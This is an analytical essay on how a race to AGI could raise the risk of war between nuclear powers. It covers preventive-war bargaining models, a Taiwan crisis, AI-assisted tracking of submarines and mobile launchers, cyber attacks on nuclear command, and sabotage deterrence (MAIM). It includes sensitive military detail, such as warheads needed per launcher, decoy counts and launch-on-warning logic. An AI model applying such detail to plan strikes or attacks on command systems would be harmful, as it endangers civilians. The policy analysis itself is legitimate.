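Fearon's condition for preventive war shows when a commitment problem is severe enough to make an attack rational. A is now the rising state and B the declining one. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ in the present period and p₂ in every later one. B's cost of war is c_B, on a scale where 1 is the value of controlling everything in dispute for one period. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that states give to each period relative to the one before.

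From the second period on, A will demand as much as B would rather concede than fight over. B knows this in advance. The most A can do to prevent an attack is to let B have everything in the first period, because it cannot bind itself after that. Even this is not enough if:

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

The left side measures how far the balance of power will shift against B, and the right side reflects what B would lose by fighting. For example, if δ is 0.95, p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.8 and c_B is 2, the left side is 0.26 and the right side is 0.005, so B attacks.

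Neither state in this model misjudges the other's strength or wants conquest. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. A state that feared a rival's AGI could reason the same way even if it never expected an invasion.

German leaders similarly feared in 1914 that Russia's growing military power would let it pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which could endanger their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could not credibly promise to hold back once it was stronger. But Fearon does not think this alone caused the First World War, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The fear of decline made them more willing to risk war.

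A simplified case shows how much the cost of war matters. Leave out discounting, and suppose that if B waits, it will get a peaceful settlement that matches its later chance of winning. B then gets 1 − p₁ − c by fighting now and 1 − p₂ by waiting, where c is the cost of the war as a share of everything at stake. Fighting pays only if:

p₂ − p₁ > c

War is worthwhile for B only if the drop it expects in its chance of winning is greater than its losses from war. If that chance will fall from 50% to 10%, B loses 0.4, so a conventional war with losses of 0.2 would be worth fighting.

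A shift in power would not normally make nuclear war worthwhile for B. If the war would cost B at least as much as giving up everything in dispute, c is 1 or more, and B's chance of winning cannot fall by more than 1. The same limit applies in Fearon's full model. A can use B's fear of war to demand more later, but it cannot take more than the whole stake, so B never gains by starting a war that costs more than that.

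This reassuring result depends on what B's leaders believe. The table shows the simplified condition under four sets of beliefs, using invented figures. Winning means stopping A from using AGI to dominate B.

| What B's leaders believe about an attack | Loss of winning chances if B waits | Cost of war as a share of the stake | Better choice for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would lead to a conventional war | 0.4 | 0.2 | Attack |
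| It would certainly lead to nuclear war | 0.4 | 1 | Wait |
| It would have a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war, plus small costs of its own | 0.4 | 0.15 | Attack |
| It would certainly lead to nuclear war, but domination by A would be three times as bad | 0.4 | 0.33 | Attack |

The belief in the last row resembles the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The belief in the third row is probably more dangerous because a government could hold it without being fanatical. Such a government might attack a few data centres, expecting the fighting to stay limited. If it was wrong, the conflict could inadvertently escalate to nuclear war.

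The result could also reverse if B believed that A would soon be able to destroy B's nuclear forces, because B would then lose its protection by waiting. A leader who expected to survive a war and stay in power while others suffered might treat the war as much less harmful than it would really be.

### Would a nuclear power really attack?

In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, argues that a state might feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even with incomplete information, if it believed a rival was close to AI that could neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Brundage calls this "preemptive war", though in the terms used here he means preventive war. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build up contacts between their armed forces, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks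 or months.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure, because superintelligence does not exist yet and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks also might not be enough to stop a rival's AI programme, and an attack on its data centres could start a war with a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over an activity that looks harmless, and cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack in support. Mueller cites the same paper for a different danger, that a state that already has AGI might attack its competitors to preserve its lead.

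Even so, Rendall and colleagues do not rule out a preventive war. They point out that during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war rather than let its rival gain a decisive advantage. They think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if it were clear that the other side's AI systems were going through an intelligence explosion.

The Cuban comparison has limits. American aircraft had photographed the missile sites, whereas an intelligence explosion would happen inside computers and might be hard to recognise from outside. Destroying the missiles before they became operational would also have removed the threat they posed, at least for a time, but destroying a data centre might gain only a few months if copies of the software and the people who wrote it survived. In the simplified condition, such a strike would prevent only a small part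 of B's loss, so it would be worth much less than is assumed in the table.

On present evidence, a deliberate all-out war to stop AGI seems unlikely. A limited attack by a government that underestimated the danger of escalation is easier to imagine, and it would be enough to put both sides' nuclear forces on alert.

### How the fear could make a Taiwan crisis more dangerous

A race could also make accidental nuclear war more likely. If both sides fear a preventive attack, each may mistake the other's higher alert level for preparation to strike.

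Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other not to shoot first. Let p_f be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and p_s its chance if B does. Neither state has a reason to break a peaceful deal as long as it satisfies this condition:

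p_f − c_A < A's share < p_s + c_B

Suppose the states are evenly matched and war would lose each of them the equivalent of 15% of what they are dividing. If striking first makes no difference, both prefer a peaceful deal to war as long as A's share is between 35% and 65%. If the side that strikes first has a 60% chance of winning, the range shrinks to between 45% and 55%, and a small misunderstanding about what the other side will accept is more likely to end in war. If the first-strike advantage were large enough to close the range, no peaceful deal would be stable.

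Fearon doubts this extreme case is common. Even in July 1914, when many European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of striking first, they did not think war was unavoidable no matter what diplomacy achieved. He thinks a first-strike advantage mostly makes other causes of war worse.

The destruction a nuclear war would cause should keep the bargaining range wide, but the prospect of it can have less effect in a crisis. A leader who is convinced that nuclear war is coming anyway will expect terrible destruction whether or not he strikes first, so he may consider only whether striking first would reduce the damage. Writing about AGI in 2025, Fearon considered a planned nuclear first strike unlikely and was more worried about "reciprocal fears in an intense crisis or nascent war". Theorists disagree about even this danger. Fearon's 1995 article notes that the economist Thomas Schelling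 thought fear of surprise attack could feed on itself between rational adversaries, while Powell argued that it could not.

Taiwan is the most obvious place for such a crisis. China claims the island, and Taiwanese factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, which AI development depends on. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait leads to war. The chip industry could also restrain both sides, since fighting could ruin factories that both want. However, a government that thought it was losing the race might welcome their destruction if its rival depended on them more.

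For example, China might begin a naval exercise around Taiwan just as an American company announces that its AI now does most of its own research. Officials in Washington might see the exercise as an attempt to cut off the supply of chips, while officials in Beijing might see American reinforcements as an attempt to lock in a permanent lead. Both could be wrong, but each would have less time to find out than in an ordinary dispute, because each would think the balance of power was about to change permanently.

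Military technology could add to the pressure. Fearon notes that American forces in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and that AI-assisted targeting could help China disable them at the start of an attack on Taiwan. American commanders would then have reason to move early, and Chinese commanders would know it. Kristensen and Korda believe that China keeps most of its warheads in storage, so it might start loading them onto missiles as a precaution. The United States could mistake this for preparation to fire. If a sensor then gave a faulty reading, the officers who received it would already think an attack was likely.

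Fearon describes a confrontation between nuclear powers as an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war. A state with weaker conventional forces can still win if it cares more about the outcome and will accept a higher risk. An AGI race could raise both bids. If leaders thought control of Taiwan's chips would decide who led the world for generations, they might accept risks they would never take for the island alone.

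Mueller, however, rejects the idea that wars start by accident and thinks the historical evidence against it is strong. In his view, leaders can usually stop after an incident if they do not want to fight, and deterrence would have to fail before an AI race led to war. This is a serious objection to the claim that a collision at sea or a misread exercise would be enough to start a war. The objection is weaker for a false missile warning, because leaders had time to call off the wars in the historical record, while a president with ten minutes to decide might believe that the war had already begun.

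### Is a fast race or a slow one more dangerous?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race could be safer because the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when states know that powerful AI is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI progress is harder to observe than a missile programme because much of it is hidden in data, code and private computing clusters.

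Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how an adversary might interpret a blockade or sanctions. If rivals used similar methods and reached similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other. She assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so the dangerous period could be long unless development speeds up.

Brundage sees the speed of competition as the problem. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He argues that companies already shorten safety tests to keep up with competitors, and that governments will face the same temptation when they adopt AI for national security. One result could be a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another so quickly that fighting escalates before people understand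 what is happening. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

The disagreement is partly about how open a race would be. Kreps's case for speed assumes that governments and companies could observe one another's test results and use of computing power. She acknowledges that a state could lose out if it reveals its progress while its rival conceals its own. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to promote secrecy, which would remove the main benefit she hopes for.

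Fearon's model suggests that transparency would prevent only wars that start from exaggerated fears. It helps with private information, but a commitment problem remains even when both sides know everything. If China could see exactly how far ahead an American project was, it might be calmer because the lead was small, or more alarmed because the lead was large and growing.

The model also gives some support to Brundage's worry about speed. The condition for preventive war compares one period with the next, so a large shift is much less dangerous when it is spread over many periods. With the earlier values of δ = 0.95 and c_B = 2, B attacks if A's chance of winning jumps from 50% to 80% in one period. B does not attack if it rises only to 52%, because the left side of the condition is then negative (0.494 − 0.5). B can accept a small loss in exchange for concessions now and bargain again later.

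Kreps may therefore be right about a race in which states mainly misjudge each other, and Brundage about one in which the balance of power changes suddenly. Nobody knows which kind of race it would be, so gradual, visible progress looks safer than developing AGI quickly in secret or hiding progress for a long time.

### Sharing power and slowing down

A commitment problem becomes less severe if the rising state gives away part of the source of its strength. Fearon shows that this can be in the rising state's interest, since it may prevent an attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for the same reason.

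Cotton-Barratt proposes early agreements to share the power that comes from AI, so that no nuclear state ever sees war as its best option. The benefits of AI could be so large that many ways of dividing them would leave every state better off than war would. He proposes sharing power as well as benefits because many people and institutions value power for its own sake. A government might refuse a share of another country's wealth if it had no say in how that country used its AI.

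Making such an agreement credible is harder. Fearon's solution works only if states can reliably transfer the source of power. AI software is easier to share than land because it is easy to copy, but the leading state could hand over one system while keeping a better one. Sharing would also spread dangerous capabilities. Giving other states joint control of the most advanced computing centres might be more convincing than promising to share what those centres produced, though it would require far more trust at the start.

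Outsiders might be able to check some of this. Brundage points out that advanced AI depends on specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers, and on large data centres, which are hard to hide. Inspectors could count chips and verify how their owners had used most of them. Cotton-Barratt suggests that in the longer run, states might let an AI system they all trust judge and enforce a treaty, which would directly address the lack of a world authority. But he thinks such systems are far from trustworthy enough, and expects the risk of war to rise before they are ready.

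Slower AI progress would also help by giving leaders more time to reach agreements and making each shift in power smaller. Cotton-Barratt favours measures that slow progress persistently, though he finds it hard to identify any. He is more cautious about temporary pauses. Progress could be more explosive and destabilising after a pause than without one, and some states might keep working in secret. In Fearon's terms, a pause could replace a series of small changes with one large jump. A well-timed pause could still be valuable if governments used it to reach a common understanding of their strategic position.

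Longer restrictions have a similar weakness. According to Rendall and colleagues, better algorithms will probably eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and counting advanced chips would then reveal much less. They put more hope in joint research on AI safety, because no state gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would show some willingness to cooperate, which might make a rival government slower to assume the worst, though it would not settle who leads in AI.

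## How AI could make states fear losing their nuclear deterrent

A nuclear power has little to gain from a war over AGI as long as it can retaliate after any attack. Its leaders would see much more reason to fight if they came to believe that a rival's AI would soon take that ability away.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to defeat a nuclear deterrent on the 80,000 Hours podcast. An attacker could find and destroy all the enemy's nuclear weapons, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the enemy's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) so that no order to retaliate gets through. Or it could shoot down the missiles that the enemy fires back. An attacker could also combine these, for instance by destroying most of the weapons and relying on missile defence to stop the rest.

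### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Modern missile submarines are very quiet, and growing ship traffic is making the ocean louder. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment says in the 80,000 Hours interview with Lalwani that nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide.

AI would have to pick a faint signal out of this noise and combine it with other clues. A steel hull slightly disturbs the local magnetic field, and a moving submarine may leave a small wake that radar satellites can detect. Swarms of uncrewed vehicles could carry sensors through the water and follow a submarine once they found it. But according to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, sending data from deep water in real time is still a long way off, so a vehicle might have to surface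 to report what it had found. Winter-Levy adds that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of vehicles, some of them in waters where the enemy could sabotage them.

Predictions of "transparent oceans" are nevertheless common. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020) presented a report arguing that it might become impossible to keep missile submarines hidden. Asia Times describes Chinese articles claiming that an AI system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. It also cites Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute in London, who point out that such a system would need layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the submarines it was meant to find.

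Sanchez is much more sceptical in the most recent detailed study, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), which examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI applied to passive sonar (listening without sending out a signal) improved detection, and the improvement was incremental. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. The study is good evidence about technologies that people can already describe, but it cannot rule out a threat from technologies that AGI might invent.

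The danger also varies by country. American submarines can hide in the open ocean, while Stefanick (2025) notes that Russia and China keep theirs near home because American attack submarines can detect them more easily. Their ports are also close to US allies, who can watch the submarines leave. Both countries compensate by making their home waters dangerous for American attack submarines. Their concern has a precedent, since the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps, such as the one between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Winter-Levy says that the United States was better at tracking them than is commonly acknowledged, though never good enough to carry out a splendid first strike.

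### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks. Finding these trucks is a more promising problem for AI, because satellites can photograph the land and the United States probably already collects more images than its analysts can study. Engineers could train a system on pictures of the launchers, many of which have appeared in military parades.

Finding a launcher is only the first step, because it can drive away before a weapon arrives. On open ground, a launcher moving at speed v for time t could be anywhere in an area of:

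A = π(vt)²

A mobile launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 140 square kilometres ten minutes after it is spotted, and about 1,260 after thirty. AI can shorten the time needed to recognise the launcher, but not the time an attacking missile takes to reach it. The defender can quadruple the search area by doubling the launcher's speed.

Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, used a RAND model to calculate how many weapons it would take to destroy a moving missile launcher. Destroying one with high confidence would take three 475-kiloton warheads from a submarine missile with a ten-minute flight, or five 100-kiloton warheads. One or two accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby would be enough. Even conventional weapons might work if fired from a few minutes' flight away, and a threat to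 use them would be easier to believe than a nuclear threat.

Decoys increase the number of warheads an attacker needs. A state with 200 launchers would present 600 targets if it added 400 convincing decoys. At three warheads per target, the attacker would need 1,800 warheads, more than New START allowed either side to deploy. Launcher crews can also move at night or under cloud, hide in tunnels, and hang netting over roads so that satellites lose track of them. If they choose their routes by a random method, AI has no pattern to learn. In a war, a state might shoot down the satellites, though this would be much more provocative.

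### The chance of finding everything

A disarming strike has to succeed against almost every weapon at once. Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single survivor could devastate the attacker. If an attacker finds each of n targets with probability p, and each search succeeds or fails independently, the chance of finding them all is:

P(all found) = pⁿ

The figures below are invented, but they show how quickly this chance falls.

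| Targets | Chance of finding each one | Chance of finding them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 submarines | 90% | 35% |
| 10 submarines | 99% | 90% |
| 200 mobile launchers | 99% | 13% |
| 200 mobile launchers | 99.95% | 90% |
| 10 submarines and 200 launchers | 99% | 12% |

In practice, the searches would not be independent. Imagine a tracking system that finds all 200 launchers 99% of the time but fails completely the other 1%, perhaps because the enemy has blinded a satellite network. Each launcher still has a 99% chance of discovery, and on average two escape. But the chance of finding them all is 99%, compared with 13% if the searches were independent. Shared causes of failure can therefore make a perfect strike much more likely, but they also make the rare failure far worse, because the enemy would keep all 200 launchers.

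Countermeasures also make the attacker's estimate of its chance of finding every launcher harder to trust. If there is a one-in-five chance that the enemy has secret camouflage that hides some launchers from the system, the chance of finding them all cannot exceed 80%, however well the system performs in tests. States can increase this uncertainty by spreading their weapons among submarines, trucks and aircraft, since a method that finds one kind may not find the others.

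### Missile defence

A defence against a large nuclear attack would have to track hundreds of missiles moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within 30 minutes. Lalwani says American defences could probably stop a single intercontinental missile but would do much worse against a barrage. According to Winter-Levy, a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

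AI could help predict a missile's path, distinguish warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. However, it would need reliable data on enemy decoys, and an enemy that knew it was being watched could alter its missile tests to make that data misleading. Decoys are also usually cheaper than interceptors.

Even an imperfect defence could frighten a rival if it were combined with a first strike. A system that stops 95% of warheads would let through about 20 out of 400, enough to destroy many cities. If a first strike had left the rival with only 20 warheads, one would get through on average, and there would be a 36% chance that none did.

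States can respond by delivering weapons in other ways. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests that states could use manoeuvring missiles, release underwater drones near ports, or smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country along drug-trafficking routes. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean and destroy a coastal target. Fearon thinks Russian worries about American missile defence contributed to its development. Poseidon must steer itself because communicating underwater is difficult, so AI can also help to preserve a deterrent.

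### Cyber attacks on nuclear command

The American NC3 system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. To prevent retaliation with a cyber attack, AI would have to find flaws in many separate networks, get in undetected, and disable enough of them at once. Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to threaten NC3, but also the hardest to assess. He says that flaws almost certainly exist, but so do defences.

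The attacker would not know whether its software worked either. A test on the real networks could look like the start of a nuclear attack, and a test on a copy would be reliable only if the attacker knew the original well. AI could also help the defender find and repair the flaws the attacker meant to exploit.

One countermeasure is to isolate the most important computers from outside networks. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that nuclear weapons are not networked and can work with technology from the 1950s, so nobody can hack them directly. Isolation is not complete protection, since the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian plant with no internet connection. Orders to fire also still have to travel by radio or cable, and Fearon suggests protecting them with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper.

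Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. A cyber attack would therefore be most useful for delaying retaliation while the attacker destroyed the weapons by other means, which again requires finding them.

### Could AGI disarm a nuclear power?

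In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even AGI could not make a disarming strike reliable. He objects to discussions that assume AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, because that assumption already implies that every defence fails. AGI could not, he says, predict a coin toss in a private room, because it would lack the necessary information. For the same reason, it could not foresee the result of an operation with thousands of uncertain steps. Engineers can improve a complicated air traffic system by watching it run every day, but nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's entire arsenal. If an AGI estimated a 99% chance of success, its owner would have no good way to check the figure.

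Fearon's other main argument is that the target would respond, and would not need AGI to do so. If submarines became visible in the ocean, for example, Russia could move its submarines to Lake Baikal and the United States could use Lake Superior, where enemy navies could not reach them. Fearon makes an exception for an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five most urgent problems. The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further than Fearon, arguing that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike may be impossible for any computer.

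This is a strong argument that a cautious government would not plan a first strike. It is weaker if AGI arrives suddenly, because countermeasures take time. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could endanger deterrence, and Lalwani agrees that a very fast takeoff could change her conclusions. But the leading state would also need time to build sensors, drones and interceptors, and its rival could probably hang nets and build decoys sooner if it noticed the danger.

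Goldstein and Salib are less certain than Fearon. They take seriously a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligence could locate an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They reply that physics limits how far the sound of a submarine's engine can travel, and that it is a mistake to assume AI can do anything. But they consider the question open and argue that an AI race looks unattractive either way. If deterrence survives, the winner will not rule the world, although it might win more wars where its rivals would not risk a nuclear exchange. If deterrence is in danger, states will take desperate measures to save it.

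Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion by describing three ways that AI could undermine deterrence:

- Autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim threatened to escalate. They could also attack command posts and nuclear weapons very quickly.
- AI could help intelligence agencies find missiles and submarines.
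- AI could influence military decisions and leave people less time to correct mistakes.

They think a race would make all of this worse by increasing tension and leaving less time for agreements.

Later in the paper, they question whether AGI would give any state a decisive advantage. A small lead might not be enough, and a large one would be hard to keep because rivals could steal or copy the leader's models. If they are right, the first two dangers are less likely to end in a state actually losing its deterrent. But they think that even the impression of such a capability might undermine deterrence, so their argument about nuclear instability does not depend entirely on AI being that powerful.

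### Why a mistaken belief could be enough

This idea goes back at least to Geist and Lohn, whose report drew on three workshops RAND held in 2017 with specialists in AI and nuclear security. They concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy by 2040 would depend at least as much on what adversaries believed it could do as on what it could actually do. They suggested that a tracking system that almost worked could be more dangerous than one that did, because it would create uncertainty. They wrote that Russia and China already seemed to believe the United States was trying to use AI to threaten their nuclear forces.

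Mueller makes the same point about AGI in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, and advises a country leading the race not to exaggerate the technology's military value. But AI companies have more influence over such beliefs than governments do, and companies attract investors by making bold claims.

The attacker and the defender also need different levels of certainty. No sane attacker should strike with only a 12% chance of finding every weapon, as in the last row of the table. But a government might find a 12% chance of losing its entire arsenal intolerable, and it could not be sure that its rival had done the same calculation. States could therefore act as if Fearon were wrong about the technology even if he is right.

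The workshops paid little attention to superintelligence, on the grounds that it would either save or destroy humanity whatever happened to nuclear weapons. Since 2018, Fearon and, separately, Goldstein and Salib have treated its effect on deterrence as a central question. In one workshop scenario, New START had collapsed and Russia had a large advantage. The treaty has since expired, but Russia does not have that advantage.

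The technical case for alarm has weakened in at least one respect, because Sanchez found little that threatens submarines. Geist himself now stresses how AI could help the defender. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI could be a "fog of war machine", better at deceiving an enemy than at locating its weapons. Some specialists at the 2017 workshops had already argued that small changes to a system's input data could make it misidentify a launcher.

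### How fear could lead to a first strike

Suppose a government wrongly concludes that its rival's AI can track most of its missiles. It might first disperse its nuclear forces by moving missile trucks out of their garrisons, sending submarines to sea and flying bombers to other airfields. The weapons would then be harder to guard, and the rival might think an attack was coming.

The government might then worry that it could not reach these scattered forces if a cyber attack cut its communications. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the government could give more people the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless it regularly receives a coded signal to stop. The Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system near the end of the Cold War, but according to Geist and Lohn, it seems to have instead chosen Perimetr, which passed the final decision to officers.

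The risk of a dead hand launching by accident would depend on how reliably it received its routine signals. If it needed a signal every hour, it would need 8,760 a year. Even if each signal had only a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the risk of an accidental launch would be almost 0.9% a year if the system had no backup.

Another response is to adopt launch on warning. Russia may already have moved in this direction. Geist and Lohn write that Russia once planned to rely on mobile missiles and give up its large silo-based ones, but its leaders seem to have lost confidence that the mobile missiles would survive. Russia reinvested in silos with the Sarmat missile. Because silos are easy targets, they see this as a move towards launching during an attack rather than after it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that states on such high alert would have to take more ambiguous signs of an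 attack seriously.

In a crisis, the government might finally consider striking first. Let q be the chance its leaders give to an imminent enemy attack, L₁ their expected losses if they strike first, and L₂ their losses if the enemy does. If they compare only these outcomes, and count waiting as costless when no attack comes, they will strike when:

q > L₁ / L₂

When both sides have secure forces, striking first hardly reduces the damage. If L₁ is 95 and L₂ is 100, leaders would strike only if they were more than 95% sure that an attack was coming. If they thought they would lose their weapons by waiting and be left at the enemy's mercy, L₂ might rise to 190, and they would strike if they were more than 50% sure. The enemy's precautions could also raise the leaders' estimate of q.

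None of these steps is inevitable. A worried government could build more decoys or send more submarines to sea without giving anyone new authority to launch. Geist and Lohn also propose verifiable agreements to keep short-range weapons away from mobile launchers, since tracking a launcher is far less threatening when no weapon can reach it within a few minutes. Such agreements take time to negotiate, so a government that expected its rival to have AGI within months might choose launch on warning because that policy is quicker to adopt.

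## How sabotage and cyber intrusions could escalate by mistake

A government that fears a rival's AGI project could try to undermine it without going to war, by stealing the software, corrupting the training of a new system or damaging the data centres. In their 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, based a theory of deterrence on this possibility. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

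### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that any great power would act against a rival racing to superintelligence, because the rival might dominate everyone else or lose control of the system. A government that expected sabotage might therefore not start such a project.

The attacks would follow an escalation ladder, starting with small, secret acts and moving to larger, open ones only if the earlier ones fail. A state might begin with espionage and covert interference, go on to open cyber attacks, and then bomb data centres or the power stations that supply them. Attacks on targets unrelated to AI are at the top of the ladder.

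Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered their critics six months later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, giving several reasons to expect stability. Advanced AI needs data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily hide them underground, and most AI companies have poor security, so sabotage is feasible. The clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and respond in steps. Early, minor attacks would also show how seriously a rival took the matter and give the other side a chance to back down.

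Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recommend supplementing threats with talks about red lines, inspections of data centres, and restraint in fortifying AI projects, since a heavily protected project could look like a bid for dominance. They argue that frightened states would attack each other's projects even without MAIM, and that MAIM would make those attacks more predictable.

### Would the threat work?

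The earliest detailed criticism came from the RAND Corporation. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, pointed out that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged. The threat of sabotage therefore gives it little reason to stop.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a country would gain V by winning the race and nothing by stopping, and its rival is certain to attack if it carries on. The attack ends the project with probability s and does further damage worth D. Leaving aside the cost of the project, the country will stop only if:

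D > (1 − s)V

If the rival threatens only the project, the further damage D is zero, and the country carries on unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works 60% of the time, deterring the country requires further damage worth more than 40% of what it would gain by winning. If its leaders think winning would bring lasting dominance, that much damage could mean a major war.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants advanced AI development halted, reaches a similar conclusion in *Refining MAIM* (2025). He argues that sabotage would usually only delay a project, because developers can restore the last undamaged copy of their software. Even the Stuxnet worm probably damaged only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. A state that needed a stronger threat would have to threaten punishment beyond the AI project, which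 would carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

Abecassis also finds a circular argument in the proposal. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when a rival has crossed the red line. To force inspections, the state might have to threaten targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and conclude that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence work. The table shows some of their objections alongside the answers from Hendrycks and Khoja.

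| What deterrence needs | Nuclear attack | Objection to MAIM | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A launch is unmistakable | AI improves in small steps | A recursion is a usable line, and vague lines can deter too |
| Warning in time | Sensors can see missiles coming | States may hide AI projects or misjudge them | Every AI race has this problem, and inspections would reduce it |
| Knowing who attacked | Usually clear | AI could imitate another country's hackers | Fear of sabotage deters whoever carries it out |
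| A response that works | Retaliation would almost certainly be devastating | A state can rebuild data centres or move its training | Sabotage is useful even if it only slows a rival |

If deterrence fails, a victim of sabotage that blames the wrong state may retaliate against a country that had no part in the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja leave this out of their answer about attribution, though they are right that deterrence can work without knowing who would carry out an attack. They are also right that a frightened government might try sabotage whether or not anyone had given it a name.

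In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on second-strike capability, so neither side had to strike first. Under MAIM, each side must be ready to strike before a rival's project succeeds, on evidence that will probably be ambiguous. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

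Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* has since put numbers on the argument, for the case in which China fears an American superintelligence. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. If so, it gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these figures imply about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described, and about a 17% chance that China succeeds in delaying American AI but the United States refuses to back down. Further escalation is most likely in the second case, but the 17% is not a forecast of nuclear war, since the United States might simply repair the damage and carry on.

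### How a limited attack could turn nuclear

Intruders may start by gaining the same access whether they want to copy an AI system, corrupt it or shut down the data centre. The victim can see the access but has to guess its purpose and how far the attacker plans to go. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that an attacker can cross an adversary's red line without knowing it. Vague red lines make this mistake easier, though Hendrycks and Khoja see vagueness as a possible advantage.

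The danger is greater when one system serves several purposes. Early in 2026, Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. The defence institute RUSI, in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, describes this as the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. RUSI notes that Amazon's cloud also hosts the American military's Maven Smart System, and that Ukraine runs its battlefield management software on a public cloud. According to the legal journal Just Security, Iranian state television claimed that the attacks were meant to identify the data centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, though it was unclear how bombing them could do that. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, but it was unclear whether the attacks affected American operations.

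The case shows that a state will bomb data centres during a war and that outsiders may struggle to work out why. It cannot show how a nuclear power would respond, because Iran was not trying to stop AGI and neither Iran nor the Emirates has nuclear weapons.

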